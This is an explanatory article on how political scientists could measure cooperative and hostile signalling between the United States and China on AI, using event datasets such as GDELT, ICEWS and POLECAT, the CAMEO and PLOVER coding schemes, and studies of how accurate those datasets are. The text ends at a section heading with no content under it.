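# Measuring cooperative and hostile signals between the United States and China on AI with event data and text analysis

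## What counts as a signal, and what the US–China record on AI looks like

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence. Their governments hold talks about its dangers while restricting each other's access to the chips and materials it needs. Political scientists have methods for turning a history like this into numbers. Some methods convert news reports into event data, which are structured records of who did what to whom and when. Others score the wording of official statements. A researcher can combine the two into an index that rises when the governments cooperate on AI and falls when they clash.

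The practical reason to want such an index is to help resolve a dispute about threats. Some strategists think that threatening a rival's AI projects would restrain a dangerous race, but the same threats might wreck any negotiation over limits. Testing this with data first requires defining a few terms.

### Cheap and costly signals

A signal is a statement or action by which one government conveys its intentions to another. For example, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The quotation comes from the official Chinese readout (a government's own summary of a meeting), which Xinhua published as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

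Xi gave up almost nothing by saying this. A leader who planned to hand every decision to machines could have said it just as easily, so Washington can infer little from the sentence alone. A costly signal is one that a government would lose a lot by sending, or by going back on, if it did not mean it. Let B be what a government gains if its rival believes the signal, c₁ the cost of the signal to a government that means it, and c₂ the cost to a government that is bluffing. When c₁ < B < c₂, only the sincere government gains by sending the signal, so the rival can tell the two apart. If c₂ drops below B, the bluffer sends it too and the rival learns nothing.

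Chip sales are a decent example. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department opened the way for licensed sales to China of the H200, an advanced AI chip from the American company Nvidia. An administration that secretly meant to deny China computing power would lose a good deal by selling such chips, and it could not recall them. The signal is still weaker than it looks, because Trump had announced the month before that the US government would take a quarter of the revenue, which offsets part of what the US gives up. China has also bought little. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 and attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips.

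Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. They distinguished four ways a signal can be costly. A government ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that it would be embarrassed to break, such as a declared policy on military AI. It sinks costs when it spends money up front that it cannot recover, as with large investments in testing infrastructure for AI systems. Instalment costs start later and recur, as with sustained verification of AI systems and accounting for the use of chips in data centres. Reducible costs also come up front, but the sender can offset them through its later behaviour, as a developer might after investing in interpretable models.

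These categories show why so much of the US–China exchange on AI carries little information. After the Shenzhen meeting, for example, Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI. He added that the leaders "didn't get into the definition", according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A commitment without a definition does not tie either government's hands, because no later act could clearly break it. An emergency line for AI incidents is more promising. If both sides staff it and use it, it carries instalment costs, because each alert means admitting to a failure. But the line works as a signal only if each side can tell when the other should have called and did not. The two governments agreed on such a line in September 2026, but Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and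 China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would call for its use.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner counted companies as well as governments as senders of signals, and one of their case studies is about the release of large language models. The definition here covers only governments, so a company's behaviour enters the record only when a government acts on or through the company.

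### Who did what to whom

An event record reduces a news report to a few fields. The record for one chip restriction would read roughly "19 November 2026; United States government; Chinese companies; imposes export restriction". It omits everything else in the report, including the reasons for the restriction.

A dyad is a pair of actors, here the United States and China. A directed dyad separates what the US does to China from what China does to the US. The chip restriction is a US action toward China. An example in the other direction is from 16 November 2026, when Mao Ning, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, criticised a declaration on AI that the US had signed with nine other countries. An undirected series would add the two directions together and would not show who moved first.

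Statements and actions also need separate columns in the data. On 10 November 2026 Bessent told an audience in New York that a new dialogue with China would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US government filed the chip restriction. A press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent's Treasury was also leading the talks with China. China's state newspaper had already complained of this pattern on 12 November, when China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) supported the AI dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting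 its own words by limiting technology exports. An index that averaged the speech and the rule would come out near zero, and a reader would wrongly conclude that little had happened in those two weeks.

Tone and stance are easier to confuse. Tone is the emotion that the language conveys, and stance is the speaker's position towards something. Mao Ning's remark, quoted in Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026), first calls AI the common wealth of all humanity, then says that nobody should draw ideological lines in this field or form closed and exclusive small circles. A program that counts positive and negative words would rate it as warm, although the remark's stance towards the American declaration is plainly hostile.

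### Why a dated series and not a narrative

Even a good historical narrative of these years has a weakness, because the historian knows how each episode ended and picks out the events that led there. In November 2026, the US filed its chip rule on the 16th, and Trump and Xi met on the 19th. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug at the meeting. These events fit the story that hostile acts don't harm diplomacy, but they also fit the story that the rule is why the leaders announced so little on AI. To choose between the two, a researcher needs a dated series, which supplies many such episodes, recorded under rules fixed in advance, along with ordinary weeks in which nobody restricted anything.

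*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes the threats that make the question pressing. They are part of a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state saw a rival bidding for dominance through superintelligent AI, it would sabotage the project, first by covert cyberattack and in the extreme case by striking data centres. The expectation of sabotage would deter every state from making such a bid.

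Such a threat could push a rival towards negotiation, since the rival has little to gain from a race that ends in sabotage. It could equally persuade the rival that declaring its data centres under a treaty would give the other side a list of targets. If the record is detailed enough to produce a good series, researchers could compare the state of the talks in the weeks after each government threat with their state at other times.

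### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports how each side described them. The Americans called the discussions "candid and constructive" and raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and objected to US restrictions on their AI sector. No joint statement followed. When Joe Biden met Xi in Lima that November, the White House announced that both sides affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the most specific point the two governments have agreed on about AI. It constrains them a little, because the leaders made the commitment themselves and its meaning is fairly clear.

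The exchange then turned to chips. On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and added 140 names to its export blacklist. The next day China's commerce ministry banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required a licence for the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant those licences. Two weeks later China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the same chip. The H200 decision of January 2026 loosened the American controls further.

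Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the leaders agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry formally announced the dialogue, but the White House at first did not. Few details had appeared by July, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The article quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who valued the talks as a way to see where China was going with AI. Her argument is a useful corrective to the theory of costly signals, because a meeting can teach each side a lot even when neither gives up much to hold it.

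The first AI talks of the new series took place on 20 September 2026, when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) gives the American assessment in its headline, while Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) uses the stock phrase "candid, in-depth and constructive". Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The headline omits the reference to the mechanism, so a coder who worked from it alone would record two "first" AI dialogues, this one and the one in Geneva.

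Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September with the agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts together. They differ in two ways. The American text uses "super intelligence" for AI, and the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council wrote "in November 2026". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also gave November for the next round. Three days after the visit, the Chinese foreign ministry's tone was still warm. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that China was willing to keep up exchanges through the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

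The reports cited here do not establish whether the November round took place. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that after the September talks, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks. In his New York speech, he said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Russian state outlet Sputnik covered that speech on 11 November under the headline *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), but the article reports no event other than the speech.

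The two leaders certainly discussed AI. According to the Chinese readout of 19 November, Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks, but the readout mentions no session of the dialogue. Trump spoke of guardrails. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which the Chinese readout does not mention. None of these accounts describes officials holding the promised round. On 24 November, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the contributor Gilad Abiri still wrote that the governments had scheduled the next dialogue for November. The record should therefore show a leaders' meeting that touched on AI, with the separate round unconfirmed.

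The chip rule has three dates. BIS dated its press release 15 November, filed the rule on the 16th, and put it into effect on the 19th, with the last two dates taken from the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres, including those abroad, that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The table below uses the effective date, which puts the rule on the same day as the Shenzhen meeting and hides that both delegations already knew of it when they met. Testing whether one event leads to another therefore requires the filing date as well.

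The table counts talks, promises, demands and agreements to hold further talks as words. An act counts as a deed if it changes what the other side can legally buy or sell. When the table lists both governments as sender, a directed series would need one entry in each direction.

| Date | Sender | Signal | Word or deed | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Both | AI talks in Geneva | Word | Cooperative, with complaints from both | Geopolitechs |
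| 16 Nov 2024 | Both | Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons | Word | Cooperative | Geopolitechs |
| 2 Dec 2024 | US | Limits on high-bandwidth memory; 140 blacklist entries | Deed | Hostile | US Commerce Department |
| 3 Dec 2024 | China | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | Deed | Hostile | China's commerce ministry |
| 15 Apr 2025 (disclosed) | US | Licence requirement for the H20 chip | Deed | Hostile | Nvidia |
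| 14 Jul 2025 | US | Promise to grant H20 licences | Word | Cooperative | Nvidia |
| 31 Jul 2025 | China | Summons to Nvidia over the H20 | Word | Hostile | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| 13 Jan 2026 | US | Case-by-case licensing of the H200 chip | Deed | Cooperative | US Commerce Department |
| May 2026 | Both | Beijing summit: agreement to start an AI dialogue | Word | Cooperative | Geopolitechs |
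| 20 Sep 2026 | Both | First AI talks under the trade mechanism | Word | Cooperative | Global Times |
| 25 Sep 2026 | Both | Washington summit: dialogue and incident channel | Word | Cooperative | Berkowitz; Xinhua |
| 16 Nov 2026 | China | Criticism of "small circles" in AI | Word | Hostile | Jiemian |
| 19 Nov 2026 | US | Rule on remote access to AI chips takes effect | Deed | Hostile | Morrison Foerster |
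| 19 Nov 2026 | Both | Leaders discuss AI in Shenzhen; dialogue round unconfirmed | Word | Cooperative | Xinhua; AsiaOne |
| 24 Nov 2026 (reported) | US | Export blacklisting of Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian firms, one with links to Alibaba | Deed | Hostile | Caixin |

Seven of the nine events coded as words are cooperative, and five of the six coded as deeds are hostile. This contrast is partly due to the coding rule, which counts talks as words. If the Geneva and September 2026 talks counted as deeds, because officials had to travel and meet, there would be three cooperative deeds and five hostile ones. The rows are also a selection of prominent events, so the proportions don't estimate how the two governments behave in general. The rows can still help check a method. November 2026 had both cooperative and hostile events, so a method that rates the month wholly friendly or wholly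 hostile has missed some of them.

Five of the six deeds come from the United States, probably because the two countries have different things to withhold. American companies design the most advanced AI chips, while China's strongest leverage is its minerals. An issue filter, the rule that decides whether a record concerns AI, could reasonably exclude the Chinese export ban because it covers gallium, not AI. The series would then contain no Chinese deeds.

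No row contains a public threat by either government to sabotage the other's AI projects. A researcher studying such threats with this record would have to use chip controls as a proxy, though a licence requirement is much milder than an attack on a data centre.

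## Choosing a source of event data: ICEWS, GDELT and their successors

A person could compile the fifteen rows above by reading the news, but a statistical test needs a record of every week, including uneventful ones. Three large datasets provide this for the whole world. ICEWS (the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System) began as a US defence project. GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone) is a free service that processes online news. POLECAT (Political Event Classification, Attributes, and Types) replaced ICEWS in 2023. Nobody designed them with AI in mind, so a researcher has to know how each would handle AI news.

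### From a news sentence to a record

Suppose a newspaper printed this on 16 November 2026: "The US Commerce Department on Monday imposed a licence requirement on advanced AI chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies." The sentence is invented, but it fairly describes the remote-access rule. POLECAT's software is a good example to follow because *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (Halterman, Schrodt and colleagues, 2023) explains it step by step.

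The articles come from Factiva, a commercial news archive. The software strips out datelines and editorial comments, and it discards round-ups of several stories, crime reports and financial news entirely. Excluding financial news is a problem here because much of the reporting on chip controls is business reporting. The software could discard an article that opens with Nvidia's share price before checking it for political events. It also deletes sentences with negated verbs, a stopgap to avoid recording events that didn't happen. It would delete a sentence reporting that Beijing "has not approved" purchases of the H200, although withholding approval can be a signal.

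The software processes only the opening of a long article. Its language model accepts at most 512 tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks), which is usually fewer than 450 words. The 2023 version approximated this limit by taking the first 1,024 characters, only about 170 English words. In a sample of 20,000 stories, 72% were shorter than 512 tokens, so most stories would fit if the software used the full limit. But if an article about the Shenzhen summit first mentioned the chip rule in its tenth paragraph, POLECAT would record only the summit.

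Next, a separate classifier for each type of event scores the text. The classifiers are copies of DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, which the team trained on labelled examples. *PLOVER Event Data Ontology* (Schrodt, 2023) puts the number of examples at 250 to 500 per category. For each event type, the team trained eight models and kept the one whose outputs were closest to those of the whole group. POLECAT publishes only the cases that score above the 90th percentile. Since each classifier works independently, one article can produce several events. Further classifiers add a mode, the particular form the event took, and a context, such as economic or military.

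The software finds the actors with a question-answering model, which picks out the phrase that answers a question such as "Who imposed the requirement?" Here the answer is the Commerce Department, and the recipient should be "Chinese companies". It then matches the actors to their Wikipedia articles to identify their countries and political roles.

Chip controls can easily be recorded wrongly at this step. When the US government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, it gave the order to Nvidia. A record with Nvidia as the recipient describes the US government acting on an American company, so a search for US actions toward China would miss it. *GENOME* (Dell'Orto and Kommandeur), a dataset that large language models extracted from newswire articles, adds a field for a third party, which could hold China in a case like this.

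The last step is to remove duplicates, since hundreds of outlets may report the same rule. POLECAT codes each document as a unit, so it avoids recording an event again each time another sentence in the article mentions it. To find repeats across articles, GENOME compares pairs of records on their actors, event types, locations and the meaning of their summaries. It links pairs that are similar enough and merges every record that the links connect, which can combine separate events. For example, a report that the US filed the chip rule might match a later analysis, which might match a report that the rule had taken effect. All three would become one event with one date, and the data would no longer show that the rule took effect three days after it was filed.

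The finished record would look roughly like this. The values follow from the coding rules and do not come from a published POLECAT file.

| Field | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Event date | 16 November 2026 | "Monday", read against the publication date |
| Actor | US Commerce Department | Question-answering model |
| Actor's country and role | United States, government | Wikipedia match |
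| Event type | COERCE | Event classifiers |
| Mode | Restrict | Mode classifier |
| Context | Economic | Context classifier |
| Recipient | Chinese companies | Question-answering model |
| Recipient's country and role | China, business | The word "Chinese" and the type of actor |
| Location | United States | Place names in the text, if any |
| Quad class | Material conflict | Follows from the event type |

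No field mentions AI or chips. A researcher who had only this record could not tell it from a restriction on Chinese steel.

### From student coders to language models

Human coders compiled the earliest event datasets. Charles McClelland started WEIS (the World Event/Interaction Survey) in the 1960s. Schrodt writes that students, cadets at the US Naval Academy and a contractor for Ronald Reagan's National Security Council coded events for it from the New York Times. Coders for Edward Azar's COPDAB (the Conflict and Peace Data Bank) placed each event on a scale from cooperation to conflict.

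Computers then took over the work, using dictionaries of phrases. TABARI searched each sentence for listed phrases such as "threw weight behind", which would be coded as diplomatic cooperation. Its successor, PETRARCH, also analyzed the sentence's grammar to work out who was acting on whom. Programs like these are fast, and anyone can trace a mistake to the entry that caused it, but they find only the phrases that someone has entered. People worked on the verb dictionaries for CAMEO, the category scheme of this generation, from 1993 to 2016. Halterman and colleagues found that the open-source version still had no pattern for demanding a change of policy, which diplomats do every day. Adding a language was also laborious. Translating 9,000 patterns into Arabic took 15 students 750 hours.

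ICEWS and GDELT both began with TABARI, and ICEWS later moved to ACCENT, a proprietary coder from BBN. POLECAT replaced dictionaries with classifiers that learn from examples, which can recognise a phrase that nobody listed and use its context. Halterman and colleagues give the example of "rolled into town", which means one thing after "an aid convoy" and another after "an armored column".

Classifiers also pick up things that the text only implies. If an article describes police dispersing a protest, POLECAT may record that somebody mobilised the police. As a result, mobilisation is rare in ICEWS and fairly common in POLECAT. A data series that switched from ICEWS to POLECAT in April 2023 would show a sudden rise in mobilisation caused by the change of software. Both datasets cover 2018 to early 2023, so a researcher can use those years to estimate how far they differ before combining them.

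### How CAMEO and PLOVER sort events

CAMEO has 20 broad categories, numbered 01 to 20, and about 250 codes in all. For example, code 16 means reducing relations, and 163 means imposing an embargo, boycott or sanctions. PLOVER, the scheme behind POLECAT, keeps only the broad categories and merges or drops some of them. The Open Event Data Alliance's *PLOVER* page lists 18 event types, while Schrodt's slides from 2023 list 16. The slides leave out crime and investigation, and rename "demand" to "request" and "disapprove" to "accuse".

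PLOVER moves the finer detail into separate mode and context fields. The event type covers what happened, the mode covers how, and the context covers why. The designers hoped that human coders would agree more often on a few broad types than on 250 nested codes. Without that agreement, researchers can't check whether a machine has applied a category correctly.

The event type, rather than the mode, records whether a government has promised an act, carried it out or ended it. Schrodt's examples of modes for coercion include seizing, banning, restricting and withholding, which are kinds of act rather than stages. A warning of a chip ban is coded as THREATEN, imposing the ban as SANCTION or COERCE, and lifting it as RETREAT. Researchers studying threats can therefore search for THREATEN, which should return the warnings without the acts that followed.

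The table below applies both schemes to episodes from the US–China record, plus the kind of sabotage threat that the record lacks.

| Episode | CAMEO | PLOVER | Quad class in PLOVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's call for more communication on AI risks | 02 Appeal | Dropped | None |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | 04 Consult | CONSULT | Verbal cooperation |
| Agreement to start an AI dialogue, May 2026 | 03 Express intent to cooperate | AGREE | Verbal cooperation |
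| Looser licensing of the H200, January 2026 | 08 Yield | RETREAT | Material cooperation |
| Mao Ning's criticism of "small circles" | 11 Disapprove | DISAPPROVE or ACCUSE | Verbal conflict |
| A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project | 13 Threaten | THREATEN | Verbal conflict |
| Rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | 16 Reduce relations | SANCTION, or COERCE with the mode "restrict" | Disputed for SANCTION; material conflict for COERCE |

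PLOVER drops CAMEO's categories for public statements and appeals. The loss is small for a study of costly signals, since governments risk little by making such statements. It is larger for a study of how diplomatic language changes, although POLECAT should still record the meeting at which Xi made his appeal.

The entry for the chip rule is more troubling because the Open Event Data Alliance puts SANCTION under verbal conflict, while Dell'Orto and Kommandeur put it under material conflict. All five hostile deeds in the earlier table are trade restrictions. If a coder labelled them SANCTION and followed the Alliance's grouping, they would all count as verbal conflict, and the looser licensing of the H200 would be the only deed left. Researchers should therefore ignore any ready-made quad class and assign their own from the event types, with a written rule for export controls.

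### What each dataset covers, and whether it still runs

*POLECAT Documentation*, the official description by Scarborough, gives POLECAT's languages, sources and schedule. The page for *GdeltForge*, an independent tool for downloading the GDELT archive, has a useful account of the files and their limits.

| | ICEWS | GDELT | POLECAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1996 to spring 2023 | 1979 onward | 2018 onward |
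| Sources | Factiva | Online news worldwide | Factiva; over 1,000 sources |
| Languages | Mostly English | 65 in machine translation, plus English | Seven |
| Text coded | Opening sentences, one at a time | Whole article | Opening of the article, as one unit |
| Categories | CAMEO | CAMEO | PLOVER |
| Updates | None since 11 April 2023 | Every 15 minutes | Hourly, posted weekly |
| Access | Free records; articles for US government users only | Free records with a link to an article | Free records; articles for US government users only |
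| Duplicates | Separate reports of one event can remain | Merges matching records and counts mentions; a different location can create a new record | Avoids repeats within an article |

ICEWS stopped thirteen months before the Geneva talks, so it contains none of the events in the US–China table.

POLECAT's start and end dates are less certain. Halterman and colleagues wrote that it covers 2010 to the present, but Schrodt and Scarborough both give 2018 as the first year. Schrodt explained that the cost of Factiva's articles and the computing time, about 16 hours for each week of data, limited how far back the team could go. Either start date is early enough for the AI talks, so the end date matters more. Dell'Orto and Kommandeur compared GENOME with POLECAT for February to June 2024, so POLECAT reaches at least the middle of that year. It is unclear whether its weekly files still appear in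 late 2026. Prospective users can first check the date of the newest file on Dataverse, the public repository that hosts it. If the files stop before September 2026, POLECAT misses the three most eventful months of talks.

GDELT has run for longer. When announcing a later version, the GDELT Project promised that the GDELT 2.0 files would continue indefinitely, with an update every 15 minutes. New event records appeared on 1 January 2026. *GdeltForge* counted 4,953 files in the event archive, which has yearly files up to 2005, monthly files up to March 2013 and daily files after that. Subtracting the 114 yearly and monthly files leaves 4,839, which at one a day suggests that the latest file dates from about the end of June 2026.

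The evidence for the autumn is indirect. GDELT Cloud, a separate commercial service, was still coding events from GDELT's stream of articles on 30 November 2026. This shows that the articles were arriving, but not that GDELT's own event table was up to date. Checking the newest event file would again settle the question.

GDELT has at least one serious gap. The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database Home* page reports a network outage from 14 June to 1 July 2025. Maryland uses GDELT's lists of articles to find cyberattacks, and it estimated that it lost 40 to 60 records for June because of the outage. The event table may well have the same gap. Nvidia announced on 14 July that it had been promised H20 licences, so more than half of the four weeks before that announcement could be missing. A researcher should mark those days as missing data, because recording them as zeros would make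 them look unusually calm.

Searching GDELT online is riskier than downloading its bulk files. In April 2026 the GDELT Project's *Scaling GDELT For A New Era* reported that GDELT's search system was dropping requests when demand was high, and announced a move to a new database. A script that counted a failed request as "no articles" would make some weeks look quieter than they were. One of the search tools also returns at most 250 articles from the last three months, according to *GdeltForge*. The bulk files avoid both problems but contain other errors, such as events from 2020 that GDELT dated to 1920.

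GDELT Cloud's events are a separate dataset from GDELT's, despite the similar name. According to its documentation, the company takes only the articles from GDELT and codes the events itself, under its own extension of CAMEO, with continuous records from 1 March 2026. It also changes its definitions over time. GDELT Cloud's *Changelog* (2026) shows that on 18 November the company narrowed "engage in negotiation" to talks in which the sides must settle something between them, such as a deal or a dispute. Talks that only discuss cooperation now count mostly as visits. The company did not recode earlier events.

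The change took effect one day before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Much of what the two governments have done on AI is discuss cooperation with nothing to settle, so the dataset's count of negotiations could fall that week even if the diplomats behaved as before. The new definition may well be better, since in a test on fresh news the company preferred the new coding in 37 of the 42 stories where it made a difference. But a researcher who wants a consistent series would have to save the articles and recode the earlier months under the new rule.

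### ICBe and coding from expert narratives

All these datasets start from news reports written before anyone knew which events would matter. Rex Douglass, Thomas Leo Scherer and colleagues instead built ICBe, a dataset they introduced in 2022, from short histories that scholars had written for the International Crisis Behavior project. The histories cover more than 400 international crises since 1918. Trained coders read them sentence by sentence and recorded each event as a thought, something said or something done, along with the actors involved.

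The category for thoughts is the most interesting part for a study of signals. A news report can show that a government issued a threat, but a historian with access to archives and memoirs may also know whether the other government believed it. With both in the data, a researcher can follow a threat from the sender's words to the receiver's interpretation and then the response. The histories also cover each event once, which avoids most duplicates.

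ICBe is no use for studying signals on AI, because its crises end in 2015. Its method would also be hard to apply to the present, because nobody outside the two governments knows what Xi concluded from the chip rule, and the archives won't open for decades. Expert histories, like any narrative, are also shaped by hindsight, and a collection of crises leaves out the ordinary weeks.

### Which source suits US–China signalling on AI

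GDELT is the best starting point for 2024 to 2026. It is the only one of the three large datasets with clear signs of activity in 2026, and its records link to articles, which a researcher has to read to find out whether a "sanction" concerned chips or steel. GDELT also publishes the Global Knowledge Graph, a table of the themes, people and organisations in each article, which can help sort events by topic. The current version of the Graph has no event numbers, so a researcher must connect it to the events through a third table that lists which articles mention which event. GDELT's main drawback is its many false and repeated records.

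POLECAT's categories suit this purpose better than CAMEO's. "Restrict" or "withhold" describes a chip control better than CAMEO's "reduce relations", and modes are easier to search than 250 codes. But researchers outside the US government don't get the articles, so they have to guess the subject from the actors and the context. That may work when the actor is the Bureau of Industry and Security, but it won't when the actor is the White House. POLECAT is therefore more useful as a check on the general state of US–China relations than as a source of AI events.

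Researchers can use the 27 years of records in ICEWS as a baseline, measuring how often the two governments responded to a hostile act with one of their own before AI was on the agenda, and how long the effect of a quarrel usually lasted. GENOME covers May 2024, so it could be used to check how the other datasets recorded the Geneva talks. But it keeps only one core event per article, so if an article on the talks also reported China's complaint about chip restrictions, only one of the two would be recorded.

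A team could also build its own dataset. Halterman and colleagues published code for identifying and categorising actors, but users have to supply their own articles and labelled examples. The classifiers need at least 250 examples for each category, more than US–China AI events alone would provide. The team would have to add examples from other trade and technology disputes and hope that the models also worked on AI events.

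Schrodt advises comparing several datasets rather than relying on one, as hurricane forecasters compare models with different assumptions. This works only if the datasets fail in different ways. GDELT and GDELT Cloud share a stream of articles, so an outage in GDELT's collection would affect both, and a quiet week in both would be weak evidence that little happened. Similarly, POLECAT and ICEWS both depend on Factiva.

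Government actions on AI are simpler to check. Export rules and blacklistings are official acts with published texts, and there are few enough for one person to record by hand, with the filing date and the effective date in separate columns. For these actions, that list would be more reliable than any of the datasets. The datasets could then be used for the statements, meetings and complaints in the weeks between, which they are better suited to cover.

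## Checking how accurate the event records are

GDELT added an average of 63 million event records a year between 2015 and 2024, according to *Research on the Development and Application of the GDELT Event Database* (Hong, Fu and colleagues, 2025). Nobody reads the records before they appear. Outsiders can't fully inspect the method either, because ONS, the UK's national statistics office, found a detailed description of only one of GDELT's algorithms. To estimate how many records are right, researchers have to take a sample and read the articles behind it.

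### Four errors and how they distort the series

Some records describe events that never happened. In *Study*, Singer quotes the network scientist David Lazer, who gave the example of a candidate "protesting" a rival's comments, which software can mistake for a demonstration. GDELT also recorded Trump as yielding when the source sentence said he was not conceding.

The software can also record old events as new ones. If an article about the Shenzhen summit mentioned China's mineral ban of December 2024, the software might record a new ban in November 2026. Journalists write such recaps mostly around summits, so old disputes would appear to resume just as the leaders met.

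A duplicate record describes a real event that the dataset already contains. Far more outlets cover a summit than a licensing rule, so a simple count of records gives the summit far more weight. The resulting series measures editors' interest as well as the governments' behaviour.

A record can also have the wrong category or direction. Hong and colleagues found a sentence about a president who planned to meet state governors and then members of the House of Representatives. GDELT recorded the House as intending to meet the president. The same mistake would turn Mao Ning's criticism of the American declaration on AI into American criticism of China. The month's total hostility would stay the same, but a test of who retaliates against whom would show the wrong government acting first. In another case, Bahrain's Shura Council condemned the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera, and GDELT recorded Qatar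 as the target. GDELT could similarly record criticism of Nvidia as criticism of the United States, or criticism of Alibaba as criticism of China.

Missed events are the hardest errors to detect because they leave no record to check, and they can make a tense week look calm. If one government threatened the other privately, the threat would not appear in any dataset unless someone told the press. The software also overlooks some events that the press does report.

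### How many records are right

In 2013, Michael Ward and five colleagues made an early comparison of GDELT and ICEWS, using protests in Egypt and Turkey and fighting in Syria in 2011 and 2012. Ward's summary for Predictive Heuristics, *GDELT and ICEWS, a short comparison*, concludes that GDELT overstated the number of events "by a substantial margin" and that ICEWS missed some. It puts the accuracy of ICEWS at about 75%, judged against trained human coders, but gives no such figure for GDELT. Ward acknowledged that nobody had a good record of what had happened, so the comparison couldn't measure how far off either dataset was.

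In *Noise in GDELT*, Beieler accepted that the data were messy but replied that GDELT probably missed fewer real events. GDELT codes whole articles but marks the events that come from the opening paragraph, and Beieler recommended that users worried about false records keep only those events. This filter lost little geographical coverage when applied to the 364,492 records from Ward's queries, but Beieler did not test whether the remaining records were more accurate. Like POLECAT, the filter would miss events that an article mentions only further down.

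Writing in *Science*, Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) estimated how many of GDELT's protest records were false. They began with 431,549 protest records from the period up to July 2014, of which 344,481 had a working link to an article. After they removed duplicates and records that were unlikely to concern a current protest, 113,932 were left. A machine-learning classifier classified only 49.5% of these as referring to actual protests, and human coders who read 1,000 records got a similar result.

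The article's best-known figure is that only 21% of GDELT's valid links indicated a true protest. Singer reported this as the share of GDELT's events that referred to real protests, which makes GDELT look worse than it is. The 21% doesn't count duplicates as true protests, so a repeated report of a real protest lowers the figure as much as an invented protest does. It is also unclear what the 21% is a share of, because 49.5% of 113,932 is about 56,400, which is 16% of the records with working links. ICEWS did much better, as about 80% of its records that passed a keyword filter were real protests and fewer than 20% of its recorded events were duplicates.

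Hong and colleagues checked GDELT records of every type. They drew 1,200 records from 2021, and each of three researchers compared 400 of them with the original articles.

| Field | Correct, English articles | Correct, other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Event type | 56% | 53% |
| Participants | 55% | 53% |

A directed series needs both fields to be right in the same record. Only about 31% of the English records would meet that standard if errors in the two fields were unrelated, though the share could be as high as 55% if the errors fell in the same records. The researchers also counted incomplete fields as correct, and apparently only one person read each record, so nobody could tell how often the readers were wrong.

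To measure duplication, the same team took 6.64 million records of events in the United States from 48 days in 2021. It counted records as duplicates if they had the same participants, type and location and fell within 24 hours of each other. By this rule, 20.6% were duplicates. The rule can merge separate events, such as two complaints about the US by Chinese officials in Beijing on the same day, and it can miss duplicates, such as two reports of a single complaint if GDELT placed one of them in Washington. The true figure may well be higher for heavily covered events, since Wang and colleagues' filters, which included a search for duplicates, removed two-thirds of the protest records with working links.

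### How many events the datasets miss

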